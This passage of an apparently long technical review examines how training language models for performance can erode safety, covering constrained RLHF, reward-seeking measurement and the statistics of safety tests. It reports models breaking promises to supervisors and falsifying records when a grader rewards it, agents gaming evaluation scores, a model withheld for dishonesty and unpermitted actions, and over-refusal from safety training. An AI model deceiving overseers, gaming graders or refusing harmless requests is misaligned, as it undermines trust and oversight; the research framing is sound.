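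The benefit may depend more on how the training is done than on when it happens. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter base model on the same reasoning data in two ways. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 22.8% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 7.5% after mid-training. Since the base model and data were the same, the difference presumably comes from the training procedure. For example, in mid-training the model also learns to predict the prompts.

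### The cost in the other direction

Safety training can also make a model less capable. *Safety Tax* (Tiansheng Huang et al., 2025), which named this effect, reports that safety training makes reasoning models worse at reasoning. If safety and performance compete in this way, a developer who restores safety after each round of performance training might lose some of the performance gained.

How much usefulness a model loses through safety training depends on the training data. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts in their new training stage while keeping the total amount of data fixed. With no harmful prompts, many harmful requests still succeeded. When all the prompts were harmful, no harmful requests succeeded, but the model refused far more harmless requests and became less useful. Much of that loss came from teaching the model that refusing is always right.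 A 25% share of harmful prompts gave the best balance between safety and usefulness.

The training method also matters, as the earlier comparison between LoRA and full retraining showed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, while preserving general ability. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about 30 minutes. The best methods significantly reduced every targeted problem, largely preserved capability, and also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not used. The best methods also beat those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

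The agents were optimizing a safety score, so their results could overstate real safety, just as a performance score can overstate quality. The unused benchmark and a separate set of long test conversations reduce that concern. The study is good evidence that the tax can be small when someone searches for ways to avoid it.

### Changes that a refusal test can miss

A model might at first refuse a request because it is harmful, and later because it expects a grader to reward refusing. Its score on a refusal test would be the same both times, but its behaviour could change once it believed the grader rewarded something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this dependence on the grader *reward-seeking* and measures it in four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed to improve capability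 and included no safety training.

Asking a model what it would do is unreliable, because it may recognise the question as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed, by training two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Because the grader and the users always disagree, a copy that follows the grader cannot be doing so to please the users.

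If $R_1$ is the share of programs with double quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and $R_2$ is the share when the grader prefers single ones, the measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1 - R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers repeated the measurement for three features of coding style and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. This required training 36 copies of each checkpoint.

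Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew relative to each of the other three authorities between the early and late checkpoints. The balance among those three changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later checkpoints had not just absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened all the gaps. Of the four main tests, however, the trend was clear on two and mixed on the other two.

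Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the opposite. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

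| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds scale, the gap between the two beliefs grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If a safety test made its purpose obvious, a developer might therefore record an improvement even though the model had become much more willing to deceive whenever it expected deception to be rewarded. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify records, showed the same pattern.

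In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so counting how often the model mentions graders would not have revealed the change.

The study followed a single run and did not compare it with an equally long run that didn't reward performance. The main evidence that reinforcement learning caused the change is that the change was specific to the grader. A further experiment also supports this explanation, since training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on coding tests raised the grader's average effect on one style feature from 33 to 86 percentage points. But that training rewarded cheating directly, whereas ordinary performance training rewards it only by accident.

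The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and the two models were trained differently. Still, the result is a reason to measure reward-seeking in each model rather than assume that it always grows.

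### Predicting which traits spread

If reinforcement learning can spread traits that nobody intended to reward, developers would want to predict which ones are likely to spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws on population genetics to suggest that how common a behaviour becomes depends on how common it was before reinforcement learning and how far above average answers containing it score.

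Suppose training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by 20. A behaviour that starts in 1% of answers ends in about 17%, while one that starts in 0.01% ends in only 0.2%. A safety test with a few hundred prompts would probably miss the rarer behaviour both before and after training. The model's developers fitted a single learning constant to one run and compared their predictions with 318 training runs. They report that the two factors together predicted the outcome better than a behaviour's starting frequency alone. The method also accurately predicted how far changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

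Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when reward-seeking spreads, and suggests that more varied training makes this more likely. For example, suppose a run has 1,000 updates spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets reinforcement from 100 updates, while reward-seeking can get it from all 1,000. With 100 kinds, the trick gets reinforcement from only ten updates, while reward-seeking can still get it from all of them. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking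 dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

Developers often add more kinds of task when a model has learned a narrow trick. This should work against the trick, but it may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader will score highly earns as much reward as one that does what its developers intended. More variety could even help reward-seeking spread.

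### The bar did not vary

None of these studies compared a high acceptance bar with a low one, or a rising bar with a fixed one. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* rewarded correct answers, a standard that stayed the same throughout. Yong and Bach compared finished models. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues kept their filter at 4 out of 5. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later points in one run, so any change in task difficulty coincided with more training.

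*Beam Model Technical Report* does suggest one way in which a rising bar could matter. Under GRPO, it predicts that the average reward, $R$, grows at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is the learning constant and $\sigma_R$ is the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. When the spread reaches zero, selection stops, including any selection for unsafe traits that happened to score well. A stricter standard or harder problems would separate the answers again and restart it. A rising bar could then reduce safety just by keeping selection going for longer. A developer who kept the standard fixed but continually supplied new problems that the model could only sometimes solve might see the same loss.

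## Training and release with a fixed safety floor

A developer can keep training for performance but limit how far safety falls by building the safety floor into training. *Constrained training* looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose measured harm stays within a limit. If $R$ is the average reward and $C$ is the average *cost*, a score for harmfulness, the aim is to

$$\text{maximise } R \quad \text{subject to} \quad C \le d$$

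Because cost measures harm, an upper limit on cost is a lower limit on safety. Developers usually keep the KL penalty as well.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models. They had people compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. A positive cost meant an answer was harmful, and they set a limit of zero on the average cost.

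To enforce the limit, they combined reward and cost in a formula called a *Lagrangian*:

$$L = R - \lambda(C - d)$$

The *multiplier*, $\lambda$, is the price of harm, measured in units of reward. Training alternates between changing the policy to increase $L$ and changing the multiplier, which grows while $C$ exceeds $d$ and shrinks while $C$ is below it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that handle images as well as text, updates the multiplier like this:

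$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\lambda(C - d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the cost is 0.5 over the limit, a multiplier of 1 grows to 1.05 and a multiplier of 4 grows to 4.89.

Suppose a model can respond to a risky request in three ways:

| Response | Reward | Cost | Net score if λ = 0.2 | Net score if λ = 1 | Net score if λ = 3 |
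|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 1 | −3 |
| Careful answer | 2 | −1 | 2.2 | 3 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0 | −2 | 0.4 | 2 | 6 |

A low multiplier favours full answers, and a very high one favours refusing everything. At $\lambda = 1/3$, full and careful answers have the same net score. With a limit of zero, the best policy gives full answers a third of the time and careful answers otherwise, for an average reward of 2.33 and an average cost of zero.

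In practice, the cost may not stay exactly at the limit. Dai and colleagues estimated the cost from a moving average of recent scores, so the multiplier adjusts late. A checkpoint saved before the multiplier adjusts could exceed the limit.

### Why the margin disappears

The harm in this example ends exactly at the limit because a policy below the limit can't be the best one allowed if accepting more harm would still increase the reward. Any limit that restricts the policy therefore leaves no safety margin.

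Suppose the model starts by giving only careful answers, with an average cost of −1. Because this is below the limit, the multiplier shrinks towards zero, and training makes full answers more common until they make up a third of all answers. The model becomes less safe, although its average cost never exceeds the limit.

The limit does stop further loss. Suppose a stricter judge puts more weight on completeness, raising the reward for a full answer from 3 to 5. The best policy still gives full answers a third of the time, but the multiplier rises from 1/3 to 1. A developer who tracks the multiplier could see the conflict between performance and safety growing even while measured safety stays the same. They would need to keep the reward's scale fixed, because doubling every reward would also double the multiplier.

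*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 for each point of average cost above zero would enforce the limit at first. Once full answers earned 5, the penalty would be too small, and the best policy would give only full answers. A fixed penalty therefore has to be large enough for the strongest performance pressure the developer expects.

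Limiting only the average also lets very harmless answers offset harmful ones. In the example, a third of the answers have a cost of 2, well into the harmful range. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), RAD, a method from the same year, addresses this by constraining the whole distribution of costs. In the simplest version of such a rule, the share of answers above any given cost can't exceed the reference policy's share. If the reference policy never gave full answers, the rule would prohibit them.

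Other successors change how developers apply the limit. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proposes leaving the model's weights unchanged and applying the tradeoff while the model writes its answer.

### Leaving room for error

The cost model is only a proxy for harm, so a policy can meet the limit and still be too harmful. Suppose a developer wants at most 5% of answers to risky requests to be harmful, and so limits the share that the cost model flags to 5%. If the cost model misses one harmful answer in five and never flags a harmless one, up to 6.25% of answers can be harmful. To keep harmful answers to 5%, the developer must lower the limit to 4%.

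The developer also has to allow for chance in the final test. With 2,000 answers, a flagged share near 4% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. To be 95% confident that the underlying share is at most 4%, the developer can require the measured share plus 1.645 standard errors to be at most 4%. This allows up to 66 flagged answers, or 3.3%.

| What the limit allows for | Highest flagged share | Harmful answers if the cost model misses 20% | Harmful answers if it misses 40% |
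|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 5.0% | 6.25% | 8.3% |
| Missed answers | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Missed answers and chance | 3.3% | 4.1% | 5.5% |

The last column matters because training can make the cost model less reliable. A harmful answer that the cost model misses earns its reward without a penalty, so training favours the kinds of harm that the cost model can't detect. If the share it misses doubles from 20% to 40%, even the strictest limit in the table lets through more harm than the developer wanted. To keep the buffer large enough, the developer would have to collect new human judgements during training and remeasure the cost model's errors.

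### Requiring high confidence

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF, a training method that adds a safety margin to allow for chance error. The method sets aside some prompts for a safety test and trains on the rest. It returns the trained model only if the test gives enough confidence that the model's average harm score is within the limit. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

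To make passing more likely, training uses a stricter limit:

$$\bar{C} + K s \le d$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost in a batch of answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of those costs and $K$ sets the size of the buffer. Suppose $s$ is 5, each training batch has 64 answers and the final test has 4,000. At 90% confidence, the average cost needs to be only about 0.1 below the limit to pass the final test. With the settings Chittepu and colleagues chose, the target during training is about 3.4 below the limit. The larger buffer allows for repeated checks on the same training data, which can make a policy look safer than it is.

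The researchers ran the method 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, allowing each run a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model. Every returned model met the safety limit on a large separate test. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would have only a 4% chance of happening, so the result supports the guarantee. But every model also passed the built-in safety test, so the experiment didn't show how well that test catches a bad model.

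In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter model at five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. The researchers ran each version only once.

The buffer didn't seem to make the model less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF model more helpful on 55 and the Safe RLHF model more helpful on 30. It also judged the HC-RLHF model more harmless on 46 prompts and less harmless on 29.

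HC-RLHF's guarantee covers only the cost model's average score, so it would hold even if the cost model missed a serious kind of harm. It also depends on users sending the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, which is unlikely if some users are looking for weaknesses.

The limit is also hard to interpret. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues left out that part of the training and used only comparisons between answers. Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so this training doesn't make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless answers.

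### Improving safety while protecting capability

Constrained training protects safety while improving performance, but developers can also improve safety while protecting performance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner took this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Anthropic's August 2026 study of AI agents that search for safer training methods. Each team of five agents worked on one problem for up to 48 hours and could not use a stronger model to write training data.

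Several benchmarks measured each problem. An agent's score depended on how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result its method closed on each one. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a large gain on one benchmark could not make up for no progress on another. They then trained a larger model with one of the leading methods for each problem:

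| Problem | Share of the safety gap closed | Size of the larger model compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2 times |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violations | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power-seeking | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Making unsupported claims | 40% | 2.7 times |
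| Hiding uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 2 times |

The percentages are probably too high, since each is the best of up to about 220 noisy results. The improvements still carried over to the unseen benchmarks and the larger models, but the gains did not generalise when the agents worked with only one benchmark. Developers therefore have a reason to use several measures of harm in constrained training as well.

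The capability condition was fairly loose. It covered general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, and rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests was entirely below the original model's. If each model answered 500 questions and the original got 60% right, a method that lowered the score by eight percentage points could still pass. The study is good evidence that safety can improve without an obvious loss of capability, though smaller losses are possible.

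Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten problems at once for about 60 hours. The researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the problems, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware of being tested. The best method used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The same type of automated test both guided the search and produced the final score, which could favour Claude Sonnet 5's method.

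These results suggest that the models could become safer without losing much performance. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a developer who then kept raising the performance bar might lose them.

### When a floor stops a release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at doing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor on two aspects of safety. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety,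 as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The decision shows that a safety floor can stop a release even when a model performs better and the developer has a strong commercial reason to launch it. It also shows that safety can decline from one version to the next as capability improves. But it doesn't show that training for performance caused the decline, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a similar model trained without that pressure.

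OpenAI also wants safety requirements to apply before release. On the day it cancelled the model, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those other safety-critical industries use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

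Outsiders can learn little from a cancelled release about the safety margins of the models that passed. Suppose two developers both require their models to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests. One developer's first four models refuse 99%, 98%, 97% and 96%, in that order, while the other's all refuse 97.5%. Each developer then rejects a fifth model that refuses only 94%. The public sees four releases and one cancellation in each case, but the first developer's margin had already shrunk from four percentage points to one before the cancellation. Outsiders would need the scores to tell the two developers apart.

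A developer can also weaken a fixed floor by testing repeatedly. A model that truly refuses 94.5% of harmful requests has about a 27% chance of passing a 95% floor on a test of 1,000 requests. If the developer tests five superficially different versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 79%. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 26 of the 39 methods flagged for cheating involved an agent resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Requiring 95% confidence that the true refusal rate is above the floor would cut the chance of passing to less than 2% per test and less than 10% across all five.

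## How to test for a hidden tradeoff

No published study appears to have changed only the schedule of an acceptance bar and measured the effect on safety. A few come close, and their weaknesses show what a better experiment would need.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, came closest. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they gave open models a known fault, such as sycophancy or a habit of gaming tests, and then trained them further on their own answers. For each prompt, a model wrote $k$ answers, and only the highest-scoring one went into the training data. A larger $k$ therefore means a stricter filter, and $k = 1$ means no selection at all. The table shows how much less or more often one model with eight billion parameters gamed its tests after training, relative to its original rate:

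| What scored the answers | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 4$ | $k = 8$ | $k = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | −17.1% | −12.2% | −19.5% | −17.0% | −9.8% |
| A separate ranking model | −14.6% | +9.8% | +4.9% | −7.3% | −9.8% |
| The model's own ratings | −22.0% | −11.9% | −7.3% | 0.0% | −7.3% |

Stricter selection had no consistent effect, but the test was probably too small to detect one. The percentages fit an original count of 41 gamed answers out of 180. If that count is right, the gap between −22% and 0% in the last row is only nine answers, which could easily be due to chance.

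Africa and Mani also compared training on answers chosen by an outside reward model with training on unselected answers. Sycophancy rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points with the reward model and fell by 0.7 without selection. It decreased in 2 of 20 runs with the reward model and in 6 of 20 without selection, a difference that could also be due to chance. Every experiment kept the strictness of selection fixed throughout a single round of training, so the results don't show what happens when the bar rises.

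In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried keeping between 25% and 100% of the training samples, and 75% worked best. But they partly rewarded safety itself, so the study can't show how a stricter performance filter affects safety.

### An experiment that changes only the bar

A researcher could start with several copies of one chat model that already refuses most harmful requests. In each of five rounds, every copy writes eight answers to each of 2,000 coding problems, and a program gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. Every copy then trains on exactly 800 of its own 16,000 answers. Only the rule for choosing those 800 differs:

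| Run | How the researcher chooses 800 answers |
|---|---|
| Rising bar | At random from answers scoring at least 0.5 in round one, 0.6 in round two, and so on up to 0.9 |
| Fixed bar | At random from answers scoring at least 0.5 in every round |
| High fixed bar | At random from answers scoring at least 0.9 in every round |
| Random acceptance | At random from all answers |
| Frozen model | No training |

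In each round, every run should train on the same number of answers, chosen at random from those that pass its bar. Otherwise, the run with the rising bar would train on fewer answers, and the researcher couldn't separate the effect of better answers from the effect of fewer. At least 5% of answers must pass the highest bar in use, which the researcher can check in a small pilot. High-scoring answers may also be longer, so the runs should train on the same number of tokens.

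Comparing random acceptance with the frozen model shows the effect of further training alone. Comparing the fixed bar with random acceptance shows the effect of selecting for performance, and comparing the rising bar with the fixed bar shows the effect of raising the bar. If the high fixed bar lowers safety as much as the rising bar does, strictness is the likely cause, and raising the bar gradually makes no difference.

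Reinforcement learning needs a slightly different design because GRPO's group average moves whenever the model improves. The researcher could vary the share of tests a program must pass to earn a reward. One run might keep the requirement at half, while another gradually raises it to 90%. Both should use the same mix of problems.

A model gate is easier to study because the researcher can measure each candidate's performance and safety once, then calculate which candidates would pass at different bars. If each accepted model becomes the starting point for the next candidates, this method works only for a single decision, and testing a longer sequence requires separate training runs.

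*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template for these controls. The team trained copies of one model on mathematics problems and changed only the source of the filter, which was the model's own majority vote, the true answer or a stronger model. The training problems, number of examples and tests were closely matched. They also ran an untrained copy through the same tests. When this copy answered 200 problems twice, 15 of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, even though it was set to give its most likely answer each time. Most of these changes came from how the server batched requests. Without the untrained copy, a researcher might have attributed them to training.

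Repeating each run with different random seeds matters just as much. With the majority-vote filter, accuracy rose by 4.0 points in one run but fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points in two others. A researcher who ran it only once could have concluded either that the filter helped or that it did harm.

### Equal steps and equal capability

The run with the rising bar will probably improve faster, so the researcher should compare the models both after the same number of training steps and when they reach the same capability. These invented results show how the comparisons can differ:

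| Checkpoint | Coding problems solved | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bar, step 1,000 | 62% | 96% |
| Rising bar, step 1,000 | 70% | 93% |
| Rising bar, step 600 | 62% | 96% |

After 1,000 steps, the model trained with the rising bar refuses harmful requests three percentage points less often than the model trained with a fixed bar. If the difference holds across enough seeds, the rising bar must have caused it, because nothing else about the runs differed. But when compared at the point where each scores 62% on coding, the models are equally safe. The rising bar seems to have made the model go through the same changes faster, and a fixed bar might eventually have led to the same loss of safety.

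If the model at step 600 had refused only 93%, the rising bar would have reduced safety more for the same gain in performance. This would be stronger evidence of a problem with the bar itself, but not conclusive, because the two checkpoints would have had different amounts of training. For example, a temporary fall in safety would make the checkpoint at step 600 look worse.

Choosing checkpoints by their coding scores also introduces error, since one of them may have reached 62% by luck. The researcher can use half of the coding test to match the checkpoints and the other half to check that they are equally capable. The comparison works only at scores that both runs reach, and the run with random acceptance may never reach 62%.

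Capability can also affect the safety score. A better coding model may complete more malicious tasks without becoming more willing to attempt them, as happened with some of the agents that learned from notes. The safety test should therefore record separately whether the model attempted each malicious task and whether it completed it.

### Why pass rates hide a shrinking margin

A refusal rate is a poor measure of how close a model is to failing. Suppose each response depends on a hidden level of caution, and the model refuses whenever that level is above zero. If caution follows a bell curve with an average of $m$ and a standard deviation of 1, then

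$$\text{refusal rate} = \Phi(m)$$

where $\Phi(m)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $m$. A refusal rate of 99.9% corresponds to an average of 3.09 standard deviations above zero, and 99.0% corresponds to 2.33. The refusal rate has fallen by less than one point, but the model has lost a quarter of its distance from failure.

A stronger attack can expose this loss. The table shows what would happen if an attack, such as a convincing cover story, lowered caution by two standard deviations:

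| Average caution | Refusals of plain requests | Refusals under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 99.997% | 98% |
| 3.09 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 2.33 | 99.0% | 63% |
| 1.50 | 93.3% | 31% |

From the first row to the second, the refusal rate for plain requests falls by only a tenth of a point, while the rate under attack falls by about 12 points. A developer who tested only plain requests would not notice the problem until much of the safety margin was gone.

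In real models, caution varies from one request to another, and an attack that works well on one model may hardly affect another. The researcher should test with several kinds of attack that were not used in training. If an attacker can adapt to each model, the attacker should get the same number of attempts and the same amount of computing power against each one.

Measures of change, such as the drift index in *SAHOO*, are no substitute for these tests.

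### Repeated attempts

Asking the same question many times can also magnify a small difference. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Over 100 attempts, a failure rate of 0.1% per attempt gives a 9.5% chance of at least one failure, and a rate of 1% gives a 63% chance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calculates that a 1% rate gives a 98% chance over 392 attempts, so results from one attempt and from 392 attempts are not comparable.

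The formula can exaggerate the danger when failures are concentrated in a few requests. If a model always answers 1% of harmful requests and never answers the rest, the success rate stays at 1% however often an attacker tries. The researcher should therefore save the results for each request as well as the average. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts before testing and reporting both the rate per attempt and the cumulative rate.

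Running hundreds of attempts on every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes making fewer attempts on each request and fitting a curve to the results to predict the success rate for many more. It also found that an attack that is less successful than another in a single attempt can become more successful as the number of attempts grows. The ranking of two checkpoints could reverse in the same way.

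Repetition magnifies the judge's mistakes too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. A judge that looked for refusal phrases found at least one successful attack on every request. Two other judges put the success rate at 80% and 50%, while a manual check found about 42%. Even a judge that wrongly flags only 1% of safe answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100, so people should check a sample of the answers it flags.

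### Keeping a test out of the acceptance process

A safety score becomes less trustworthy once a developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose 16 candidates all refuse 95% of harmful requests, and each is tested on 500 requests. Each measured rate has a standard error of about one point, so the highest of the 16 scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. A developer who picks that candidate will probably record an improvement that doesn't exist.

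*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect over many rounds. Models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a small, fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The experiments measured accuracy and left the models' weights unchanged, but choosing models by a reused safety test would create the same bias.

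Luck can also raise a relative bar. When a candidate is accepted with a lucky score, the next one has to beat that score on the same questions, so the recorded bar rises even if the model hasn't improved. An experiment on rising bars should test each accepted model on fresh questions to measure how much the bar really rose.

Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions they never used to choose which version to keep. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, with only a tenth more evaluations. An error of 5.7 points is still too large for most safety comparisons, so a sealed safety test should use many more questions.

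The test stops being independent if the developer changes the training in response to its results. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a way to reuse a test safely. The system receives only a pass or fail result for each candidate, and the method divides the allowed chance of error among all possible sequences of decisions. Ten pass-or-fail decisions have 1,024 possible sequences, so splitting a 5% error allowance equally would leave about 0.005% for each. Reusing the test reliably can therefore require very strong evidence.

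Few studies of self-improving systems have met these standards. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 papers that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the final system on tasks not used in selection, and 22% checked the results of at least two complete reruns.

### How many prompts and how many runs

The size of the test depends on the difference the researcher wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs roughly this many prompts:

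$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 1,060 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 14% and 37% | 50 |

The third and last rows describe the two models from the caution example, first with plain requests and then under attack. Testing under attack takes only about a twentieth as many prompts.

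Giving both models the same prompts can further reduce the number of prompts needed. If the less safe model fails on every prompt that the safer one fails on, plus another 1% of prompts, about 800 prompts are enough to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. The reduction is smaller when the models fail on different prompts.

A perfect score also doesn't rule out failures. If a model has a failure rate of $p$, its chance of passing all $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so a model with no failures in 300 prompts could still fail 1% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Results by category are less certain because each category has fewer prompts. A model that passes all ten prompts about fraud could still fail on a quarter of such requests.

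Xu and colleagues show that a small safety test can mislead. With ten prompts, self-training seemed to lower refusals by ten points, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts. Three later measurements showed falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. They concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, so a serious loss is still possible.

More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose the refusal rate has a standard deviation of two points across runs that differ only in their random seed. With three runs for each bar, the difference between the two bars' average refusal rates must be at least about 4.5 points to be statistically significant. With eight runs for each, it must be at least about 2.1. Testing the three models from each bar on a million prompts would measure their refusal rates precisely but give little information about what another run would produce.

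### Testing at every checkpoint

Regular tests can catch a temporary loss of safety, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 checkpoints, each test uses a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5% to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate at any one checkpoint then takes about 4,400 prompts per model, compared with 2,300 without the correction.

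Africa and Mani used this correction when they compared seven training methods on four kinds of fault. With 28 comparisons, a result needed a p-value below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, to count as significant. One method reduced test-gaming in 20 of 27 runs (p = 0.019), which would be significant in a single comparison but was not after the correction.

Bonferroni's method is stricter than necessary when neighbouring checkpoints give similar results. A researcher can keep more statistical power by choosing the final checkpoint as the main test in advance and using the others only to describe how safety changed. Another option is a single test of whether the safety gap between models trained with rising and fixed bars widens during training.

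ZayxShawn's betting test limits the chance of error for each decision, not for the whole run. Testing 20 checkpoints this way therefore still requires a correction or an error budget like those for model gates.

These corrections reduce false alarms but make real losses easier to miss. To show that every checkpoint is safe enough to use, the researcher should instead check whether each result rules out a loss larger than the non-inferiority margin.

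### When the safety score is wrong

A large test can still mislead if the judge misreads the answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada found this in a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). They trained four chat models on five harmless datasets. One contained general instructions, and the other four had answers that a program could check: GSM8K (school mathematics), Science10k (science questions with written reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

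For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers tried four settings of LoRA, which trains a small add-on, and made five passes through the data. After each pass, they measured the model's accuracy and gave it 1,840 safety questions from four test sets. They used the safety classifier Llama Guard to label each answer as harmful or not. They also measured perplexity, using another language model to estimate how unnatural the answers were.

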